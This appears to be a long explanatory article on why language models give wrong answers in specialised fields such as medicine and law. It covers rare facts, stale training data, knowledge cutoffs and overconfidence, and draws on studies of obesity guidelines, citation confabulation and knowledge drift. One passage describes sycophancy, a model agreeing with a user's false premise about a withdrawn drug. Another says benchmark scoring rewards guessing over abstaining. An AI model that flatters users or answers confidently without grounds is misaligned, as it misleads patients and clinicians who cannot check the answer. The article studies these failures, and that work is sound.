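# Overconfidence and outdated training data as causes of wrong LLM answers in specialised fields

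## How a language model comes to give a wrong specialist answer

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and programmers ask them specialist questions, as do patients and clients. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong and read just as well. Researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination. A model can give a wrong specialist answer because it never learned the fact, because it learned a version that is now out of date, or because it misjudged how likely it was to be right and answered anyway. These causes have different remedies, but a test that counts only right and wrong answers cannot show which cause produced an error.

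### Training, stored knowledge and retrieval

Developers build an LLM in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of each passage in an enormous collection of text. Each prediction is followed by small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stressed that the statements in this text are not labelled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent writing and has to approximate them.

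The model then goes through post-training, in which human raters or automatic graders score its answers and further training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This stage turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it affects how often the model declines to answer and how sure its answers sound.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. A model names the capital of France correctly because its training text contained that fact thousands of times, which made "Paris" by far the most probable continuation. The weights contain no list of facts that an editor could correct line by line.

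A model's knowledge cutoff is the latest date its training data covers. Nothing published after that date can have influenced the model's weights, but people keep using the model for months or years afterwards.

Retrieval is a way around this limit. Software searches the web or a database and passes the documents it finds to the model along with the question, so the model can answer from them. The quality of the answer then depends on whether the search found the right document and the model used it properly.

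### One question and its wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the guidelines of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity to illustrate the problem. A treatment that was appropriate under the 2018 edition may no longer be recommended under the 2024 edition. A doctor in Seoul might ask an LLM which drugs to consider for an adult with obesity who has not lost enough weight through diet and exercise, and when to stop a drug that is not working.

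*2018 Korean Society for the Study of Obesity Guideline* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the answer as it stood in 2018. Drug treatment was an option from a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25. Clinicians were to consider orlistat, lorcaserin, the combination bupropion/naltrexone, or liraglutide at a dose of 3 mg. They were to change or stop the drug if the patient had not lost more than 5% of body weight within three months of starting it. Another combination, phentermine/topiramate, could not be used because the Korean drug regulator was still reviewing it.

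Much of that answer is now out of date. In February 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked for the withdrawal of lorcaserin because of a possible increase in colorectal, pancreatic and lung cancer, according to the review *Obesity–An Update on the Basic Pathophysiology and Review of Recent Therapeutic Advances*. By 2024 Korea had approved phentermine/topiramate and two newer drugs that imitate gut hormones, semaglutide and tirzepatide. *Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* (Lee and Oh, 2026) describes drugs of this type as central to modern treatment, with average weight losses in trials of about 15% for semaglutide and over 20% for tirzepatide. The stopping rule still uses a 5% threshold, but the three months now begin when the patient reaches the maintenance dose. A doctor who counts from the first day, as in 2018, could stop a drug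 before the patient has had a fair trial of it.

One wrong reply would be to prescribe orlistat and stop it if the patient has lost less than 8% of body weight after six weeks. Orlistat is a real drug and the rule looks like a real one, but the figures are made up. An invented answer like this, which was never correct, is called a confabulation. OpenAI researchers found a case outside medicine when they asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one of their doctoral dissertations and got three different titles, all wrong.

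Another wrong answer would be to repeat the 2018 recommendation, including lorcaserin and a review three months after the first dose. Every part of this answer matches a real guideline. The error is stale recall, in which a model gives an answer that was correct when its training text was written but no longer is. A doctor who relied on it would look for a drug that regulators have had withdrawn from the market, and might overlook the drugs with the largest effect.

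Either reply could also give no sign of doubt, neither naming the guideline's edition nor suggesting a check. The lack of any warning is a separate fault from the wrong content. With the same gap in its parametric knowledge, the model could have replied that it had no reliable information on the Korean recommendation, or that its information dated from 2018 and the society had probably revised the guideline since. The doctor would then have known to look it up.

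### Missing knowledge, outdated knowledge and misjudged confidence

The example contains all three causes. *Missing knowledge* means that the model never learned the fact in a form it can reproduce, because the training text mentioned it too rarely or not at all. *Outdated knowledge* means that the model learned an older version of the fact, which was once true but no longer is. *Misjudged confidence* means that the model overestimates how likely an answer is to be right, and so gives an answer it should have withheld or states it too firmly.

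Missing or outdated knowledge makes the content of an answer wrong, and misjudged confidence leads the model to give that answer instead of abstaining (declining to answer). OpenAI classifies responses to questions with a single right answer as accurate responses, errors or abstentions.

A hypothetical example shows how abstention can reduce wrong answers. Suppose a model has the correct, current answer to 70 of 100 guideline questions. It gives 10 wrong answers if it abstains on 20 of the other 30, and 30, minus any lucky guesses, if it never abstains. Its parametric knowledge is the same in both cases, and so is the number of right answers, apart from lucky guesses. However, a model that abstains too readily will also withhold some of the 70 answers it could have given correctly. Ideally, a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a property called calibration. A model is overconfident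 when its average confidence exceeds its average accuracy.

Outdated and missing knowledge lead to different kinds of error, although a model that gives the 2018 recommendation also lacks the 2024 one, or at least fails to produce it. An invented answer is based on little, so asking again may well bring a different one, as with the dissertation titles. The 2018 recommendation comes from real documents, so a model can repeat it consistently. A user who searches for confirmation will even find some, because the paper by Seo and colleagues is freely available online and still lists lorcaserin. Confidence in that answer would have been reasonable in 2019, and it became misplaced because of an event in the world, not a change in the model.

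A change in the true answer after the model's cutoff is known as knowledge drift. A model may also recall an outdated answer because its training text contains both the old and new editions of a guideline, with the old one better represented. Consistent with this, Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff date.

Each multiple-choice question in TempoMed-Bench offers the newer guideline's recommendation, the recommendation from the guideline it replaced, two medically plausible options that match neither, and "I don't know". The results therefore show whether a model chose the outdated recommendation, picked something that neither guideline contains, or abstained. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, chose the outdated recommendation about 15% of the time.

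### Errors with other causes

Many wrong answers have nothing to do with what a model has stored or how confident it is. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) has some good examples from physics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues gave 50 unpublished research calculations to AI agents, which are models equipped with tools, and examined what went wrong. The agents could run code and, in one of two conditions, also search the web.

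Some of the errors came from faulty reasoning rather than missing or incorrect information. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. On another problem, GLM and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both used five-dimensional formulas from the relevant paper without adapting them to the question, which was about four dimensions.

Web search can fill a gap in a model's knowledge, but it can also lead the model to misread the question. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had web search, it took its starting data for one problem from a published paper, although the question specified different data. Without search, it used the data in the question.

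A model may also give a wrong answer because it agrees with a mistaken user, which researchers call sycophancy. If the doctor in Seoul writes "lorcaserin is still on the Korean list, isn't it?", a model may agree even though it would have given the current list in reply to a neutral question. Asking the neutral question is a fair way to distinguish sycophancy from outdated knowledge, which is the likelier cause if the model still lists lorcaserin. If it leaves the drug out, the model had the current information and the user's wording led to the error.

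These causes can overlap, and researchers can rarely tell from a single wrong answer which one produced it. To find out, they usually have to vary one thing at a time, such as the wording, the date in the question or the documents supplied.

### Why specialised fields are exposed

Specialist facts are rare in the text that language models learn from. For example, the BMI threshold for obesity is 25 in Korea but 30 for Western populations, and English-language text presumably contains the Western figure far more often. A model that has not learned the Korean threshold well may therefore answer 30 when asked about Korea.

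Specialists also revise their rules often. The Korean society issued revisions in 2003, 2009, 2012, 2014, 2018, 2022 and 2024. Guan and colleagues constructed a question with two versions that differ only in the year they name. Both describe a 45-year-old Korean woman with a BMI of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, a blood sugar measure in the diabetic range and a fatty liver. Under the 2022 edition she does not have obesity, because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 edition, which requires doctors to look beyond BMI to other measures of body fat and the state of the organs, she has clinical obesity. Publication adds a further delay. The society's journal published the English-language paper on the 2024 edition in 2025, so a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 could not have learned from it.

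The answers also have to be precise. Lee and Oh note that the Korean guidelines allow drug treatment from a BMI of 25, while regulators have approved the available drugs only from a BMI of 30, or 27 if the patient also has a weight-related illness. They advise doctors to satisfy both criteria. A general essay on obesity could safely say "in the high twenties", but a prescriber who gets only one of these figures may treat the wrong patient.

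Finally, the people who ask often lack the knowledge to check the answer. An obesity specialist would question an answer that mentioned lorcaserin. A patient probably would not, and a doctor from another field, who has more reason to ask than a specialist, might not either. The style of the answer doesn't help them judge it, because it is equally fluent whether the content is current, superseded or invented.

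LLMs can still do specialist work well. In the tests by Chandra and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems with web search, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 46 without it. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists from neighbouring specialities much longer. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong to the graders at first, but the experts who had set the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions.

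These problems were new, but an agent could derive the answers by applying known techniques to a changed case. Reasoning alone cannot establish which drugs a committee listed in its 2024 guideline, or what filing deadline a legislature wrote into a statute. A model could reason correctly from the clinical trials to a sensible treatment and still misreport what the Korean society recommends.

The physics problems needed memory as well as reasoning, so the contrast is not simply between the two. Many of the problems depended on detailed formulas from published papers, yet the agents did nearly as well without web search as with it. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But a correct formula from a 2021 paper is still correct in 2026, and an agent that half remembers it can try to rederive it, whereas a half-remembered guideline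 can only be checked against the current document.

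## Missing knowledge: why models learn rare specialist facts badly

Each time a fact appears in the pretraining data, it shifts the model's weights in much the same direction, so thousands of appearances reinforce it. If a fact appears only once, training on everything else can then weaken the effect of that single shift. A model should therefore recall common facts better than rare ones.

### Recall and frequency

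Kandpal and colleagues tested this on an earlier generation of models in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear rarely. For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both the question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate on questions with more of these documents. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues found that models answered reliably from memory only about popular subjects.

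The pattern holds for current models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right title, authors, year and journal, and another model judged whether it was relevant. These checks produced a score from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more scholarly works, although for V4 Pro the trend across all 24 topics was close to zero because it did well on nearly all of them.

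For 16 models of known size, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.81 for climate change and 0.35 for rural school dropout. Making a model ten times larger helps as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. Model size and the number of works together explain 60% of the variation in scores.

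The references the models gave are consistent with this explanation. The correct ones from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled more of the less-cited literature. Llama 3.2 1B, an even smaller model, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to the same 1971 book, listed with different publication years.

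The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often the topic appeared in the training text. It also affects how hard the task is, because a model asked about rural school dropout had only a few dozen correct answers available. Smith co-founded the service that checked the references, but his co-authors found that its verdicts agreed with human ones 94% of the time, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

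### From classifying statements to generating them

A fact's rarity in the training text explains why a model lacks it, but not why the model gives a false answer instead. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Their argument links generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid.

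The plausible texts a model could produce fall into two sets, valid texts (V) and errors (E). A pretrained model assigns a probability to every text. Its generative error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

The same probabilities can serve as a classifier. Suppose a test consists half of valid texts, drawn from the distribution that the training data came from, and half of errors picked at random from E. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of the test that it gets wrong is err_iiv, for "is it valid". Theorem 1 is then:

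err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half test. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the classifier wrongly accepts it, the model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Wrongly rejected valid texts also lead to errors, but less directly. Suppose they make up 10% of the training distribution, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Most of that 10% falls on false texts, because there are few valid texts and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/|E|.

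The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid texts, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it favours changes that improve predictions. If the model gave these texts too much or too little total probability, scaling that probability down or up would be such a change.

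If a birthday is absent from the training text, a model cannot tell the right date from the other 364. The classifier can do no better than chance, so its error rate, err_iiv, is about one half, and the model will be wrong almost every time it gives a date. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it classifies spellings well and rarely misspells a word.

### Facts that appear only once

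Nobody can list the facts that are missing from a training text, but it is possible to estimate how many questions will concern them. Kalai and Vempala did this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the *Nature* paper extends their result to questions and abstentions. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. With a probability of at least 99%,

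err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with its answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ again measures miscalibration. The term containing N allows for chance and shrinks as the training data grows.

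The singleton rate comes from the Good-Turing estimate, a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the share of items in a sample that have appeared exactly once to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

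The bound holds even if a model gets the once-mentioned facts right. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once, and guesses only about facts it has never seen. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, so perfect memory would not take a calibrated model far below the bound.

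In an invented example, certain pairs of drugs must be taken some number of hours apart, from 1 to 100, and no pattern predicts the number. The training text contains one million statements about 250,000 of these pairs. Of these, 200,000 pairs appear once each and the other 50,000 appear an average of 16 times each. The singleton rate is 200,000 divided by one million, or 20%, even though 80% of the pairs appear only once. If users ask about pairs in the same proportions as they appear in the text, about 20% of their questions will concern pairs that are not in it. The model can only guess at those, with a 1% chance of being right, so its overall error rate will be just under 20%. Because of its correction terms, the theorem guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 6% with one million statements and no miscalibration, and over 16% with 100 million.

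Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship experimentally. They trained very simple language models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. False statements rose more slowly than single-appearance facts partly because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. The relationship was also positive when they fine-tuned larger language models (trained them further on a smaller set of texts). Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, because it deliberately miscalibrated the models so that they put more probability on facts they had learned well.

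### Which specialist facts the bound covers

The theorem assumes that the training data is free of errors and that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in that data. Real text contains errors, and specialists presumably ask about obscure matters more often than the theorem assumes. Both differences should raise the error rate.

A further assumption is that the pretrained model is calibrated. OpenAI stresses that hallucinations are therefore inevitable only in models that have had no post-training. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Post-training can bring a model closer to this behaviour, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark scoring rewards guessing instead.

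The assumption that matters most for specialist fields is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. Legal citations are nearly arbitrary. The citation of an American court decision gives the volume and page where it was printed. The year narrows down the volume, but nothing about the dispute predicts the page. Section numbers in statutes are similar, but neighbouring sections usually deal with related matters, so a model can give a nearby number and still be wrong. Famous cases and much-used sections appear so often that the bound hardly applies to them.

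Rarity may not be the main reason for false references, however. Kalai and colleagues point out that publications tend to appear many times, in CVs, on web pages and in other papers' reference lists, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem applies less well to dosages, because drugs come in a limited number of strengths and related drugs often have similar doses. With five plausible doses there are four wrong answers, so the term 2/min|E_c| is 0.5, and a singleton rate of 20% does not guarantee any minimum error rate. A model that guesses will also be right more often.

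Other specialist facts follow from patterns. Drugs whose names end in "-pril" belong to a class of blood pressure medicines that can raise potassium levels, so a model can give the right warning about one that was rare in its training data. Many real drug interactions, unlike the invented ones above, follow from which liver enzymes break the drugs down. The bound applies best to names, numbers and dates that a person or committee assigned.

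### Would a larger model store enough?

If models keep growing, they might eventually store even the rarest facts. In theory, their capacity is already large. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 trillion bits. An institution's founding year takes about 9 bits, so the model could store over 200 billion such facts if its parameters did not also have to store grammar and everything else.

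Models need repetition to fill that space. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such estimates are too low because earlier researchers trained their models too briefly. In their tests, the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word). But they used tiny models and at most about 50,000 made-up facts, and each fact could appear up to 40,000 times in training, far more often than a recommendation found in a single committee document would.

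*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured how much size helps in practice, using 1,400 questions that range from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For models of a given size released between September 2023 and June 2026, release date made no significant difference, whereas on reasoning tests small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83% and Claude Fable 5 scored 81%, but even the leading models answered only 22–28% of the most obscure questions. That gap is partly a result of the test's design, because Li sorted questions into levels of difficulty according to which models could answer them. The test also gives no credit for declining to answer, so it understates what cautious models know.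 Smith and colleagues' formula implies that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, while V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the main problem is now recalling facts rather than storing them. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts accounted for much of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% from the least-visited. It could recall 84.6% of the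 stored facts from the most-visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-visited.

Reasoning before answering let models built for reasoning recall 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts. GPT-5 also recalled 83% of its stored facts when each question followed the order in which Wikipedia states the fact, but 74% when the question reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice tests. A model might therefore state a drug's rare side effect when asked about the drug, but fail to name the drug when asked what could have caused the symptom.

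Some of what looks like missing knowledge is thus knowledge that the model has stored but fails to recall, and better training or more reasoning could help with this. That may be less true of specialist facts. Wikipedia is widely copied and likely to feature heavily in training data, so even its least-visited pages are probably better represented than a national guideline or a county court ruling. A larger model or longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that never appeared in the training text and cannot be inferred from it.

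### Do specialist models solve the problem?

Developers can also help small models by training them further on text from one field, exposing them to the field's facts more often. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, compared Google's general model Gemma 3 4B with its medical counterpart of the same size, MedGemma 4B. MedGemma answered 53.3% of the questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six recent medical models with the general models they were built from and found gains on most of its datasets. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), further training on German medical text narrowed the gap between small models and much larger general ones, although some of the resulting models mixed languages and gave wordier answers.

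Specialised training does not always improve a model's answers. *MedMeta* (2026) tested models on drawing conclusions from medical studies. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, did better than Gemma when both worked from memory, but the difference disappeared when they received relevant documents.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, September 2026) found that UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on medical text, did worse than the general 2024 model it was based on. When choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and the medical model 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. When judging whether a term in a health record was jargon, they scored 58.8% and 53.1%, a statistically significant difference. In 368 cases only the medical model was wrong, and in 367 of those it had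 labelled an ordinary term as jargon. The medical model was also more overconfident on both tasks.

Keng and Sun then examined which parts of each network contributed to the answers, and found that they were largely the same in both models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed how heavily the model relied on existing knowledge more than where that knowledge was stored. The study covers only one pair of small models, and recognising jargon is a different skill from recalling a dose. But other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises work from 2024 which found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and hallucinate more as they learn more of them.

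## Outdated knowledge: how facts go stale and why the model does not notice

Repetition in the training text helps a model recall a fact, even if the fact has since changed. If an old drug dose or tax threshold appears thousands of times in that text, the model can recall it easily and still be wrong.

### Facts with start and end dates

The correct answer to many questions depends on the date. Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania from January 2015 to January 2023, and Josh Shapiro has been governor since then. The question "Who governs Pennsylvania?" therefore has a definite answer only for a particular date. If the user doesn't name one, it is normally the day they ask.

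Knowledge drift has occurred when the correct answer at a model's knowledge cutoff, a(c), differs from the correct answer today, a(today). Whether a fact has drifted therefore depends on the model's cutoff. The change of governor in January 2023 is drift for a model with a September 2022 cutoff, but not for one with a 2024 cutoff.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) classified models' answers by comparing them with dated lists of everyone who had held a position. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023 with a training cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Wolf. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it answered Tuchel, although the coach was Luis Enrique.

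Both answers are stale recall as defined earlier, but Elbadry and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They call the Wolf answer "obsolete-current" because he was still in office at the training cutoff, so his name was the best answer the training data could support. They keep "stale recall" for answers like Tuchel, whom the club had already replaced by then.

The model also named Bilić as the 2026 coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva. The coach was Jelavić, and no one named Bilić appears on the club's recorded list of coaches, so the answer was a confabulation.

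An anachronism is an answer that was once true but was already wrong for the date in question, where the error is not due to changes after the model's training cutoff. For example, Llama-2 named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, well before the model's cutoff. Sharp owned Dynabook by then.

The period during which a specialist fact holds is often less definite. For example, when the 2018 Korean advice on lorcaserin expired depends on whether a doctor follows the Korean society or the US regulator. Elbadry and colleagues avoided such cases by choosing changes with an exact date, and left shifts in scientific consensus to future work.

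### Changes after the cutoff

The older a model's cutoff, the more facts may have changed since. Developers publish cutoffs for some models in product documentation, such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The gaps below run from the end of the stated cutoff month to 5 December 2026.

| Model | Published cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|
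| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | 8 months (22 months) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 21 months |

The most capable models in the table have fairly recent knowledge. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest of the four Claude models, has by far the oldest, so a company that chooses it to save money gets older facts. The gap between a model's knowledge and the present also grows while the model stays in use. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old. For many other models, users cannot work out the gap. In *How Stale Is Your AI?*, Jozefiak (2026) compiled dates for 20 current models in September, and developers had published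 a cutoff for only 10 of them.

A single cutoff date can also seem more precise than it is. The Claude dates in the table are what Anthropic calls reliable cutoffs, the dates up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Haiku 4.5's is February 2025, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, its training data runs to July 2025. The model has therefore seen some text from those last five months but may know little about what changed in them. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains little about the last months before any cutoff.

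Google DeepMind warns of a larger gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model's cutoff is March 2026, but its knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, 14 months earlier. The warning does not name the domains, so an accountant cannot tell from it whether the model's knowledge of tax law ends in 2025 or 2026.

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source actually matches. They estimated it by checking which dated versions of the same documents a model predicted best. In the earlier models they tested, the effective cutoff often differed from the official one, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. Outsiders still have to estimate how current models were trained. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, did so by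 asking models questions about dates, and stresses that all the results are estimates.

### Old and new versions in the same training data

A model can also give an outdated answer even when the newer one was in its training data. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a reversal in intensive care. Doctors used to think that tight control of blood sugar benefited critically ill patients. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, found that it led to more deaths than conventional control.

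Every current model has a training cutoff long after 2009, so the cutoff cannot explain why a model would recommend intensive control today. Its training text presumably includes the old advice, the trial and a lot of later discussion of both, some of which repeats the old advice in order to reject it. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting all of this text, regardless of which recommendation is current.

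Wu and colleagues found that models of GPT-4o's generation often endorsed both a current recommendation and one that contradicted it. However, the researchers had written the contradictory versions, so the models may have been accepting plausible statements rather than recalling outdated recommendations.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 real cases from 2010 to 2024 in which one person replaced another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. They compared the probabilities a model gave the two names after a plain question ("Who is the...?") and after one with a date on which the newer person held the post. They counted a case as a conflict if the older name was more probable after the plain question but the newer name was more probable after the dated one. The newer name also had to reach a minimum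 probability after the dated question, which excluded cases where the model had probably never learned it.

The four models dated from 2024 and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They favoured the older name in 53–54% of all cases, but conflicts made up only 4.1–10.3% of the cases that met the minimum. Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, favoured the older name in roughly 4,700 cases, of which 596, or about one in eight, were conflicts. In the rest, the newer name was too improbable even with a date, or the date did not put it ahead. So these small models failed to learn the newer fact well much more often than they knew it but did not use it.

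Putting a short date before the question ("In 2023: ...") made the newer name more probable in 61–81% of the conflicts. The researchers had selected these conflicts because a dated question favoured the newer name, so the result mostly shows that a second way of giving the date usually works too, not how many stale answers a date would correct. An instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked in only 15–42% of conflicts.

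These figures compare the probabilities the models assigned to two names, and do not count answers the models wrote. The models had no post-training, and when they wrote freely, they often named nobody and produced a definition or other text instead. No cue consistently led them to write the newer name.

The researchers also traced where in the network the date has its effect. They recorded a model's internal state at one layer while it processed the dated question, then copied that state into the same layer while it processed the plain one. At the most effective layer, this made the newer name more probable in 72–85% of conflicts. The copying worked best in the upper layers of all four models.

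Hossain and colleagues suggest that such conflicts arise because the training text repeats the older version more often. This is only a hypothesis, because they did not count how often each name appeared, but some of their results fit it. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021, which had left enough time for the new name to enter the training text but perhaps not enough for it to appear as often as the old one. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts over changes in 2022–2024.

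*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested a wider range of models, 67 in all, on a reform in Vietnam. On 1 July 2025 the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform. But when a plain question gave an old address, 14 of those 20 answered with the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding only a date raised this to as much as 100%. The old address may itself have led the models to answer with the old province, but people with old addresses are the ones who need the new one.

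The position of the date also mattered. Chatbot developers can put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. This comparison used only 80 addresses and one run per model, but it suggests that a chatbot can have today's date and still answer from an old version of the facts.

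Multiple-choice questions can also hide outdated knowledge. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Nakshatri and colleagues (2025) in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when answering in their own words.

### Looking for drift inside the model

If a model's internal state differed when a fact was out of date, software could detect that difference and warn the user. Elbadry and colleagues looked for such a difference using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, with dates from the open database Wikidata. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and company owners, and each question named a year from 2010 to 2026. They tested six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They labelled a fact as drifted if the correct holder for the year in the question had taken over after the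 model's cutoff.

Each layer of a language model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Elbadry and colleagues trained probes for each model to distinguish drifted facts from unchanged ones, using the activations at the start of the model's answer. They tested the probes on facts the probes had not been trained on.

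They measured the probe's success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen drifted fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The years in the questions made the task too easy at first. An answer can have drifted only if the question is about a time after the cutoff, so a probe could do well just by telling "2026" from "2012". AUROC was 0.94–0.98 with all years included, but fell to between 0.83 (Gemma-2-9B) and 0.95 (Llama-2) when the researchers used only questions about years after the cutoff.

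This control leaves some clues in place. A question about 2026 allows more time for a change than one about 2024, and football clubs presumably change coaches more often than companies change owners. A probe could use both clues without detecting anything about what the model knows.

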